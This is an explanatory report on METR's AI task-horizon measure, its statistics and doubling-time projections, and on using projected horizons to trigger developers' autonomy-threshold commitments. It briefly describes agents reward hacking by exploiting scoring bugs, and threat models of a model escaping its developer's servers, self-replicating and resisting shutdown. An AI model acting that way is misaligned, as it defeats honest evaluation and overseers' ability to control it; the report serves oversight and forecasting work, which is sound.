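# Projecting AI task horizons as an early warning of autonomy thresholds

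## The task horizon and the commitments it could trigger

The task horizon (or time horizon) of an AI agent is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes at a chosen success rate. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, so that it can do a job in many steps without a person directing each one. An agent with a "50% horizon" of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Several AI developers have promised to take precautions once their models reach certain levels of capability, including the ability to work independently. Extending this trend might give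 them months or years of notice before their models reach those levels.

### What the horizon measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and set AI agents to work on the same tasks. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. A 56-minute task is to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster on graphics chips. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's task horizon is the human time at which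 the curve passes 50%. Using 80% instead gives a stricter and much shorter horizon.

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. It times professionals who have about five years' experience on average but start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore advises readers of its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

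The time a task takes a human is a good predictor of whether agents will fail at it. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of that time accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation in models' average success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of this work, suggests that agents often have the skill and knowledge for each step but go wrong when stringing many steps together.

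The task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take a human. It is most often misread as the time an AI can work unattended. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task well within two hours. An agent that runs for a week does not necessarily have a one-week horizon. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

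The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, so it does not mean that a model has an even chance on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Misunderstandings of this sort are common enough that MIT Technology Review remarked on them when METR last updated its chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

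OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds in the original paper. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the measurements with new tasks, some far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

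### If-then commitments and autonomy thresholds

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a certain capability, its developer will have certain protections in place, and will delay releasing or even developing the model if they are not ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, calls the capability a tripwire. Its main example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to ensure that even a determined user could not get this advice from the model, and that a terrorist group could not steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that could not do both would have to avoid deploying or even storing the model. Part of the appeal is political, because people can make the same promise whether they expect the danger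 within a year or never, since it requires little of them until the capability appears.

By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind. In May of that year, sixteen companies made a strongly worded pledge in Seoul to adopt something similar. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a company that cannot keep the risks below its own thresholds will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

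Some of the tripwires concern what a model could do by itself, without a malicious user. An autonomy threshold is a level of independent capability at which a developer has said it will act. Developers have named two main such thresholds.

The first is the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets out two ways to reach it. Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress could run at double its normal pace, plausibly in part because research has been automated. Anthropic singles out AI research because faster progress there could bring on all the other dangers in quick succession. According to Anthropic's record of its policy changes, a version from March 2025 also had a lower threshold,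 at which models could do all the work of an entry-level researcher.

The other threshold is survival without human help. A model that crossed it could get money and computing power, copy itself, and keep running after its developer wanted it stopped. Kwa and colleagues list "self-replication and adaptation outside human control" among the dangers that justify measuring autonomy. In December 2023, OpenAI made model autonomy one of the four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. One reason it gave was that a model needs autonomy to escape its developer's servers and acquire resources.

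The consequences of crossing such a threshold vary, and the promises have become weaker in one important respect. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the steps it plans to take regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to alone. It argues that if careful companies stop while others go on, the least careful set the pace. At the threshold for automated research, its own plan includes ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development work, and a public risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. The industry list goes further and asks for security good enough to stop the best-equipped attackers, including states, from stealing a model. An early warning is more useful where a missed deadline would halt development than where it would lead to another report, though even a report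 takes time to prepare.

### Why use a projection

A gate is a rule that ties a measurement or projection to a required action. For example, a hypothetical developer might set a gate that applies once the 50% horizon is projected to pass 167 hours, about a month of human work, within the next six months. The developer would then start no new large training run until better protection for its model weights is ready. The crossing date is the date when the projected horizon reaches 167 hours.

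One advantage of such a rule over testing each new model for the dangerous capability itself is that anybody can understand the unit. A board member or legislator who couldn't interpret a score of 62% on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) has a fair idea of what a week of a programmer's work is.

The horizon can also compare models of widely different ability. Models soon solve nearly everything in an ordinary benchmark, and models from five years ago score zero on a test hard enough for this year's. Kwa and colleagues designed the horizon to avoid this problem, and it puts GPT-2 and o3 on one scale although their horizons differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Without such a long record, the trend would not be visible. The researchers also trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any single model, because if their tasks are too easy, every model's horizon will be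 too high but the rate of growth will change little.

The strongest reason to use a projected horizon is that a test can find a dangerous capability only in a model that already exists. By then, someone could steal the weights from the developer's servers, and staff may already be using the model. Protections against theft by a well-funded state can take years to build. The Carnegie Endowment's primer suggests leaving a buffer by starting the "then" part of a commitment when tests show that the capability is fairly near. It also describes how a company could forecast when its own models will reach the capability and plan its security work and hiring backwards from that date. A projected horizon could provide both the buffer and the date.

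Anthropic's research threshold covers a doubling of progress that the company observes "or expect[s]". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said explicitly that it was not relying on current models. A day earlier, the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had given the company's view that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This precedent shows that a forecast can trigger a threshold before any released model does. The forecast rested on the company's own judgement, but a published trend in task horizons, measured in hours, would at least let outsiders check the calculation.

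### What the gate has to assume

A projected horizon can work as a gate only if four conditions all hold. METR or someone else must measure today's horizon well, and the trend must continue. Someone must also be able to state the autonomy threshold as a number of hours, and that number must be right, because a good measurement cannot make up for a misplaced threshold. Finally, an agent's performance on the test tasks must predict its performance on the dangerous ones.

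The measurement is weakest for long tasks, which are the ones that matter for a warning. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision of the task set, had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best models, the revised set gave a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The November 2026 set has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are also estimates.

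People who know the data well have misjudged the trend. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, having already raised the figure above what the long-run trend implied. About seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reported that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours, and that her forecast now looked much too conservative. The new estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, underestimation is the worse error for a warning system, because a projected crossing date that is too late reduces the warning time the projection was meant to provide.

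It is hard to state a threshold in hours. Anthropic's threshold refers to replacing staff and to the pace of progress, but not to task length. In a later note on METR's site, one of the main contributors to the original paper warned against using a simple rule to convert between the two. The speed-up that a research team gets from an agent depends on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work by hand, and doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that the agent takes over. Hours may also be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond thirty minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore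 a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The remaining question is how closely the tests resemble the dangers. METR's tasks are tidy and mostly about code. When METR applied the same method elsewhere, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, according to the same note on METR's site. A model trying to survive on its own might well have to open accounts and navigate web pages, so its programming horizon could make it look more capable of survival than it is. The same problem arises with research. In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is a normal part of its own researchers' work, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. The same models could complete a week's worth of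 programming, so a threshold based only on the programming horizon would have overstated how close they were to automating that kind of research.

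## How a horizon is computed from test runs

Calculating a task horizon from an agent's test runs is simple enough to do by hand for two tasks. The method's weaknesses matter most for the strongest models, because those models solve nearly all the tasks in METR's set.

### Tasks and pass marks

Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), the set of 228 tasks that METR used for most of 2026, combines three collections. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplies 66 single-step questions that take a person a few seconds, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. HCAST supplies 157 longer tasks, which take from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies five research engineering problems, all rated at eight hours. In one, the agent must repair a language model whose internal word table has been scrambled.

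METR sorts the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks. For example, making a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five crossword belong to the same family. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so a large family provides less information than the same number of unrelated tasks would.

Each task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. Many scoring programs return a pass or a fail. Others return a number, and for those METR sets a pass mark at the level of human performance. In HCAST, the pass mark is the score the human testers were trying to reach. Kwa and colleagues explain that in RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

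### Running the agent and checking for cheating

Before the real test, METR connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries its commands to the computer. METR tries the combination on a small separate group of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then it starts six independent runs on every task (earlier evaluations used eight), each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process. In theory this takes about a day, but METR says it takes at least one or two weeks in practice because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repairs.

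The scaffold makes some difference. In January 2026 METR moved from its own system to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute, and compared the two by running five models on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, although METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better on the old system.

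An agent can pass a task without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. To find it, METR searches the run records for telltale keywords, has language models look for suspicious behaviour, and flags further runs by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR also rewrote or removed some tasks for TH1.1 because they were too easy to cheat on. This stage depends on judgement, and a missed hack distorts the horizon estimate most on the longest tasks, where there are few other results to outweigh it.

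### Fitting the curve

For each agent, METR looks for the curve of the following form that best matches its results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the predicted chance that the agent passes it. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The fit estimates two numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so p is σ(0), or one half. The slope sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

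The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = (h/t)^β

Doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success if β is 1 and cuts them to a quarter if β is 2. The two fitted parameters also give the horizon at any other success rate, so METR does not need a separate fit for the 80% horizon.

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks six times each. It passes a two-hour task five times and a ten-hour task three times, so its odds of success are 5 to 1 on the shorter task and even on the longer one. The odds are even when t equals h, so h, the agent's 50% horizon, is ten hours. For the two-hour task, the formula gives (10/2)^β = 5, so β is 1.

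With only two task lengths, a curve can pass through both results exactly. With 228 tasks no curve can, so a computer searches for the h and β that make the actual results most probable. It does this by maximizing the sum, over all tasks, of

w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where S is the share of runs that the agent passed and w is the weight of the task. The expression is close to zero when the curve gives a high probability to what happened, and strongly negative when the curve was confident and wrong. The weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting it as 16 and counting it as one, and METR found in a note of 20 March 2026 that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

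METR fits each agent separately and does not use release dates in the calculation. As Fithian points out, the steady exponential growth in horizons is therefore a finding rather than an assumption built into the fitting method.

### The confidence interval

METR uses a procedure called a bootstrap to estimate how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks in the set. A computer draws families at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, then fits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times in the original paper. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval.

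Most of the width comes from the choice of tasks, so more runs on the same tasks would do little to reduce it. In 83% of the pairs of agent and task that Fithian examined, every run had the same result. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and had the chances of success given by the fitted curve. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks.

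New tasks help narrow the interval around an estimate. When METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates can also change when the tasks do. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its previous interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. METR says most of its new estimates lie within the old intervals.

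The bootstrap treats each human time as exact and the shape of the curve as correct, so the published intervals are somewhat too narrow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human times and found that this widened the intervals by 14%. The effect of the choice of curve is harder to express as a percentage, because it depends on how close a model's horizon is to the longest tasks in the set.

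### Easy tasks and the slope

Failing a very easy task can lengthen an agent's estimated horizon. For example, the agent with the ten-hour horizon might also attempt a one-minute task six times. Ten hours is 600 minutes, so its curve gives odds of 600 to 1 that it passes each run. If it passes all six, the fit hardly changes, and the horizon is 9.8 hours. But if it fails just once, the best fit becomes a much flatter curve, on which such a failure is less unlikely. This curve has a β of 0.23 and a horizon of 67 hours, almost seven times as long as before.

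An example with only three tasks exaggerates the effect, but it also appears in METR's data. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours, compared with 12 for the real one. The slope, calculated from METR's figures, rose from about 0.6 to about 1.

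Only Opus 4.6 changed substantially in this test. It had the longest horizon of any model at the time and passed most of the tasks in the set, so its curve was fitted mainly to results on tasks much shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, an agent that passes 80% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours if β is 2 and 16 hours if β is 1. Failures on much longer tasks would show which value is right, but TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours.

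For about a year, a mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. The program subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the sum it was maximizing. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a curve from fitting noise. Here the penalty, which METR now considers poorly motivated, made every curve slightly too flat, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

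In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues tested different amounts of regularization and found that the choice hardly affected the trend. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of an hour or two, and the test set included plenty of longer tasks. The amount of regularization mattered a year later only because the models' horizons had moved closer to the length of the longest tasks.

### Other curves

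In the March note, METR tried eleven other ways of turning the results for Opus 4.6 into a horizon. Several keep the logistic curve but reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks. One of these caps the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, since people also fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Another gives all AI models the same slope. Others use a different curve, such as the Weibull, which comes from the study of survival times, where a failed task corresponds to a death. A few assume almost nothing about the curve's shape and average the success rates on tasks of similar length.

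Among reasonable methods, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest. Most alternatives to METR's method gave shorter horizons, by up to 35% for recent models. All the estimates still fall within the published intervals, which are very wide.

METR also tested which curve predicts best. For each model, it left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared the curve's predictions with the model's results on the omitted family. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the smallest error on both measures METR used. A separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. For Opus 4.6, a shared slope gives a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with 12 hours under METR's standard method.

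Fithian repeated the comparison, and the shared slope did better on eleven of twelve measures. Two more flexible statistical models, which let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, did better still, but mostly for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the flexible curves were almost the same as the shared-slope curve. Anyone setting a gate today could therefore ignore the flexible models, but should probably use the shared slope, or at least know that the standard method gives a longer horizon. The longer horizon would trigger the gate sooner, which may be the safer error, but a developer who later corrected it would appear to be loosening its own rule.

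### Saturation

A test suite is saturated when models solve nearly all of its longest tasks, so it can no longer measure those models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), TH1.1 was "now nearly saturated", although METR had released the suite only at the end of January. By then, a few tasks could change a result substantially. Leaving out the 34 tasks with public texts lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful of eight-hour tasks.

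In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its results. METR could give only a minimum for the model's 50% horizon, "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes these figures from a report in The Decoder and adds that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR has since warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos Preview was still the last model on the chart when Fithian analysed the data in October.

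Two more imaginary agents, with horizons of 60 and 600 hours and a β of 1, illustrate the problem. The first should pass 98% of one-hour tasks and the second 99.8%, a difference that a few wrongly scored runs could hide. On five 16-hour tasks, the first should pass about four and the second nearly all five. The second agent is ten times as capable by METR's measure, but on these longer tasks their results would differ by only about one pass. If an agent passed every run of every task, the fit would not produce a finite horizon, because a longer horizon would always match the results slightly better.

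This kind of ceiling is acceptable for comparing last year's models. It matters more for a gate, which applies to the newest and strongest model, because that model's horizon reaches the ceiling first. A result of "at least 16 hours" is enough to trigger a gate set at 16 hours, but it cannot show that a model is still below a gate set at 40 hours. The hypothetical gate is set at 167 hours, more than five times the length of the longest task in TH1.1.

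The wide interval also makes timing uncertain. The upper limit for Mythos Preview is about 6.5 times the lower one, or 2.7 doublings. Using TH1.1, METR measured one doubling every 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, the interval spans nearly a year of progress. A developer who needed six months' notice could not tell from this measurement whether the six months had already begun.

The remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR did in November 2026. These take time to make, and Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of that update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Fithian also warns that longer tasks may not follow the earlier pattern. Difficulty for AI could level off for tasks that take humans more than a day, as it does between two and thirty minutes, or it could rise more steeply.

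A new task set can also change which side of a threshold a model is on. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2.3 hours on the original set and 3.6 hours on TH1.1, so a developer with a threshold of three hours would have had to act on the second figure but not on the first. A threshold written in hours therefore has to specify the task set and what happens when METR replaces it.

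## From a doubling time to a crossing date

Three numbers are enough to turn a task horizon into a crossing date: the horizon of today's best model, the threshold in hours, and the doubling time. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is

T = D × log₂(H₁/H₀)

Here H₀ is today's horizon, H₁ is the threshold and D is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. For example, a threshold four times today's horizon is two doublings away.

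Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The hypothetical gate's threshold is 167 hours, or one working month, which is 13.9 times as long and 3.8 doublings away. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, reaching it would take 27 months, until spring 2028. METR's update of November 2026 gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which shortens the wait to 14 months and moves the date to spring 2027. The interval around that estimate runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months, so the wait could be 8 to 19 months. The earliest date in that range, October 2026, was wrong, because the best models in the November update had horizons of about a working week.

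### How errors carry over into the date

If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 24 hours instead of 12, one of the 3.8 doublings had already happened, and the crossing comes one doubling time sooner. On the recent trend, that is 3.6 months, whether the threshold is a working month or a working year. In general, if the horizon estimate is off by a factor of k, the date moves by D × log₂ k, where D is the doubling time.

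With a doubling time of 3.6 months, we can convert the known weaknesses of the measurement into shifts in the crossing date. The people whose times set the length of METR's tasks differed a good deal in speed. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between them would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, which would shift the date by a little over four months. Taking account of the people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28–47% and make the date one to two months earlier. Giving all models the same slope would delay it by two months. The statistical uncertainty has a larger effect than any of these. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the crossing 18 months away at the lower limit and 5 months away at the upper.

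An error in the threshold has the same effect as an error in the horizon. If a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 84 hours but the threshold is set at 167, the warning comes one doubling time late.

An error in the doubling time shifts the crossing date more for distant thresholds, because the error repeats at every doubling. The table starts from a task horizon of 12 hours and counts a working year as twelve working months, or 2,004 hours.

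| Doubling time | Wait until a working month | Wait until a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 27 months | 52 months |
| 4.9 months | 19 months | 36 months |
| 3.6 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| 2.1 months | 8 months | 16 months |

METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months for the doubling time leaves the date of the first threshold uncertain by 11 months and the date of the second by about 20. Uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon adds 13 months in both cases. A developer can therefore narrow the date more by measuring the current model better if the threshold is below about 300 hours, and by estimating the trend more precisely if it is higher.

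Errors in the starting horizon and the doubling time tend to occur together. The newest model is the last point used to fit the trend, so overestimating its horizon raises the starting level and steepens the trend, both of which make the projected crossing date earlier. Starting the projection from the fitted line instead of the newest model's own estimate removes part of this problem.

### Estimates of the doubling time

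METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. The estimate depends on which years are included. The seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper is based on models from 2019 to early 2025, and means that horizons become 3.3 times as long each year. METR also suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this.

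Later estimates mostly showed faster growth. After the release of GPT-5, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave separate figures for 2024 and the first part of 2025, and judged progress to be about 50% faster than the historical rate. Using the tasks revised in January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a new figure for models since 2023 but could not compare growth over the whole period because it had not re-estimated the oldest models. *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter, recorded METR's next revision on 20 February, after Opus 4.6 was added to the chart. The newsletter also fitted its own trends to the best models since 2024 and to the last six months alone.

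| Date of estimate | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months (210 days) |
| August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days |
| August 2025 | January to August 2025 | 135 days |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| February 2026 | since 2019 | 183 days |
| February 2026 | since 2023 | 123 days (interval 100–149) |
| February 2026, newsletter's fit | since 2024 | 100 days |
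| February 2026, newsletter's fit | last six months | 45.5 days |
| November 2026 | frontier models, new tasks | 3.6 months, or 110 days (interval 64–149) |

The two long-run figures, 210 and 183 days, are slow mainly because they include the years before 2023. The shortest doubling time, 45.5 days, would have taken the horizon from 12 hours to 167 hours in under six months, by August 2026, but nothing close to that happened. A six-month window contains only a few record-setting models, and one high estimate among them can halve the apparent doubling time.

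The newest figure, from the update by Kinniment and colleagues, is a doubling time of 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase each year. METR's naive projection, which extends the current trend, reaches 200 hours in July 2027. Starting from a 40-hour week in late November 2026, reaching 200 hours takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months. The projection applies to work that a computer can check. The update also included some tasks that call for judgement, but Faisal notes that there were too few to predict how fast models will improve on them.

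On METR's projection, the horizon passes 167 hours in June 2027, about a month before it reaches 200. The hypothetical gate applies once the crossing is less than six months away, so it would take effect in December 2026. With a doubling time of 4.9 months from the same starting level, the crossing moves to September 2027 and the gate takes effect in March 2027. With a doubling time of 2.1 months, the gate should have been in force since September 2026. In December 2026, a developer bound by this rule could not tell from METR's estimate whether its obligation had begun three months earlier or would begin three months later.

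Some of the acceleration may come from the task set. Fithian found that a model needs little extra ability to get from two-minute to thirty-minute tasks. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, is near the start of the trend since 2023, and nearly three of the doublings after it fall within this range. Those doublings would shorten the measured doubling time even if the underlying progress had been steady. They cannot explain the later growth, however, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past this range in February 2025, with a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the best horizon still doubled almost four times in the following year.

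The human completion times are a second possible source of error. METR has timed people on few of its longest tasks, and if its estimates for the others are too long, it has overstated how fast task horizons grew in 2025. ErnestScribbler found that most such problems have little effect on the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A 10% change would move the crossing date by about six weeks over 3.8 doublings. The exception is a bias that can't be detected in the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons are growing faster than measured.

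Evidence from outside METR's tasks suggests that the acceleration is real, at least in some fields. The research organisation Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found no comparable acceleration on a fourth, a set of machine learning problems called WeirdML. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

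### Straight, rising and flattening curves

All the dates so far assume exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time. The crossing comes sooner if each doubling takes less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and later if each takes more.

These projections all assume that the first doubling after Opus 4.6 takes 3.6 months. If growth is exponential, so that every later doubling takes equally long, the horizon reaches a working month after 14 months and a working year after 27. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, it reaches them after 12 and 19 months, and if each is 10% longer, after 16 and 37. The shape of the curve therefore moves the working-month date by two months in either direction and the working-year date by eight to ten. If doublings kept getting 10% shorter, the horizon would become infinite after three years.

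The data barely distinguish these curves. After two doublings, the fastest and slowest of the three are only about three weeks apart, while the horizon of a single strong model is uncertain by several doublings. Moss (2026), one of the statistical critiques of METR's chart that Fithian lists, fitted several growth curves to METR's existing results, including straight, rising and flattening ones. They fit about equally well but led to very different forecasts. More data of the same quality will not quickly show which curve is right, because the curves differ mainly at task lengths that METR can hardly measure.

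The choice therefore rests on arguments about what drives progress. One of the lead researchers on METR's original paper thinks growth will probably become superexponential eventually. An AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, since no task would be long enough to push its success rate below 50%. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives, growth must become faster than exponential before then. The argument doesn't establish when that change would happen, and it could be well after the horizon has passed a working month.

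Cotra argues that longer tasks are easier to divide among workers. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split, because each action depends on everything before it. A month of programming usually divides into parts, and a year of it nearly always does. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them could plan a large project and hand out the pieces, and together they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers can do their parts without understanding the whole might itself take two months. But even partial success would make tasks beyond 80 hours less difficult than their length suggests.

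Another reason is that AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If better models keep shortening the time to the next ones, the curve bends upward. But the recent doubling time of 3.6 months already includes some of this effect, so a forecaster who adds all of it to that trend counts part of it twice.

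There are also reasons to expect growth to slow. Part of the recent speed-up probably comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and its successful attempts shape its later behaviour. Developers increased their spending on it quickly from a low base, and they cannot keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. The pattern Epoch AI found fits this explanation, since programming and mathematics have answers that a computer can check, which suits them to this training. Growth may already be slower outside test suites. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew far less from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

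Whether growth is exponential depends on the unit it is measured in. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues that AI capability has no scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. A developer whose threshold is set in hours can set part of this problem aside, because it needs only a forecast in hours. But the lack of such a scale also means that nobody has a theory of why the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line, and therefore of when that trend should stop.

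A small change in the definition of a horizon can produce a much steeper curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as a person, since people also fail long tasks more often than short ones. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and the essay predicts that models will match people on tasks of all lengths around 2026 or 2027. Part of the steep rise comes from the definition itself, because the horizon becomes infinite as soon as a model is more reliable than people at every task length. The horizon also depends on human failure rates, to which METR gives little weight because the people it timed had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

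### How earlier projections fared

The seven-month trend has already failed one test. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025, it implied a horizon of under three hours a year later. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the lower limit of 5.3 hours was well above the projection. The trend would not have reached 12 hours until May 2027, so it was off by 15 months, and the error in time is what matters for a gate. METR had tentatively suggested a faster rate for 2024, a doubling every three to five months, based on six data points, which seemed too few to rely on. That rate gave a better forecast, with a range of 4.4 to 13 hours.

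Other forecasts from 2025 overestimated the pace of progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, included a superexponential curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the curve, since the next models would have needed a horizon roughly ten times as long within months. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the end of the year, had a horizon of only about five hours even at 50%.

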